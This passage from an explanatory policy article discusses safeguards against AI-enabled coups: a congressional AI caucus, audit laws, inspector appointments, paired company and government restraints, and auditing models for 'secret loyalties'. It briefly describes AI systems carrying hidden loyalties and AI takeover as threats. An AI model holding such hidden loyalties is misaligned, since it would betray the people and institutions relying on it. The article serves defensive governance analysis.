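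More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI caucus chaired by two Democrats and one Republican. It plans to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction, using its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. But a caucus can't compel anyone to testify, so it will depend on the goodwill of the people it wants to check. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act to require audits when AI systems help to build new ones. She may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The new version might restrain companies better but not last as long, since a later Republican majority would have little reason to defend it.

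### When leaders install their allies

A leader could also use a warning about coups to strengthen his own position. When Davidson announced the Forethought report online, one commenter suggested that in a cynical world, leaders would respond by installing allies to supervise or run AI companies and by acting against people they disliked, so that any coup would at least be carried out by someone on their side. The commenter added that such leaders might even speed up the race with China, but called this food for thought and did not really endorse it.

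Someone replied that fear of the other side can indeed make people want more power for themselves, but that only one person or a small, tight group can win such a contest. Supposed allies often turn on each other, they argued, so it is safer to join with everyone else to prevent any coup. In a third comment, someone agreed that this was the right strategy but doubted that leaders would see it, pointing out that the United States and the Soviet Union kept supporting dictators of very doubtful loyalty during the Cold War.

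The reply depends on the assumption that a leader who installs allies is already competing to seize power. He may only want to stop a rival, and a friendly inspector would serve that purpose well. A law requiring "a qualified federal inspector" at every AI company would let him appoint an ally, even though its text mentions neither friends nor rivals. To judge the law, a legislator has to ask who appoints the inspector, who can dismiss him, and who else sees his reports.

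Presidents normally staff such bodies from their own administrations, so Trump's choice of his own officials for the Force isn't evidence that he is planning anything of this kind. But a president with such a plan could appoint a very similar group, so it matters that someone outside the administration can see what the Force does.

### Restraining both sides at once

Lawmakers can avoid betting on companies or the government by adopting opposite safeguards together. For example, they could pair the inspection law with a second law that lets companies refuse dangerous government uses of their systems. Suppose the second law halves the government risk and raises the company risk by a third, the reverse of the inspection law's effects. If the effects multiply, each risk falls to 1/2 × 4/3, or two-thirds, of its original level. The total falls from 6% to 4% whether the risks started at 3% each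 or at 1% and 5%.

The first law may weaken the second, because a government with inspectors inside a company can threaten to shut down its training if it refuses a contract. The Pentagon has already shown that it will punish a supplier for refusing. Companies would need a court that can act quickly on their behalf, including by reviewing the inspectors' orders. Another danger is that a president and a chief executive cooperate, in which case the inspectors would be ordered to look away and the company would not want to refuse.

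Strengthening people who belong to neither side helps in that case. Hadshar wants legislatures and courts to have excellent AI systems of their own, so that the executive isn't the only branch with them, and she would also give investigative journalists access to the best models. A committee could then use AI to look for the same gaps in the law that a president's system had found. But each new group of users makes theft or misuse more likely. If Congress, the courts and the army all bought their systems from one company, a single secret loyalty in that company's AI could affect all three. Hadshar concedes that tools that help people coordinate would also help people planning a coup.

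Using several suppliers reduces the danger that their AI systems all share a secret loyalty. Davidson told AXRP that two companies that train their AI separately could have their systems audit each other for secret loyalties. Rivals would, however, have a commercial reason to exaggerate what they find in each other's models. Davidson thinks several well-regulated projects would be safer than one central project, but that a central project designed with great care might still be better than the current situation, because so little now restrains either the companies or the executive branch. Competing companies may also cut corners on safety to stay ahead. Davidson says that preventing coups and preventing AI systems from taking over are most likely to conflict in the choice between one project and several.

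Independent audits could cover the government as well as the companies. An auditor would check a model for hidden loyalties before the army bought it, and later check whose instructions the army's version puts first. But auditors may be lenient with a company they rely on for work or a president who can dismiss them. To reduce this risk, companies could pay for audits through a common fund, and a court could draw each auditor at random from a list approved by senior legislators from both parties.

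This would be slow, and it would give another group of people access to valuable code and military secrets. Either party could also block all audits by refusing to approve anyone. The law could deal with that by keeping the previous year's list in force until both parties accept a new one.
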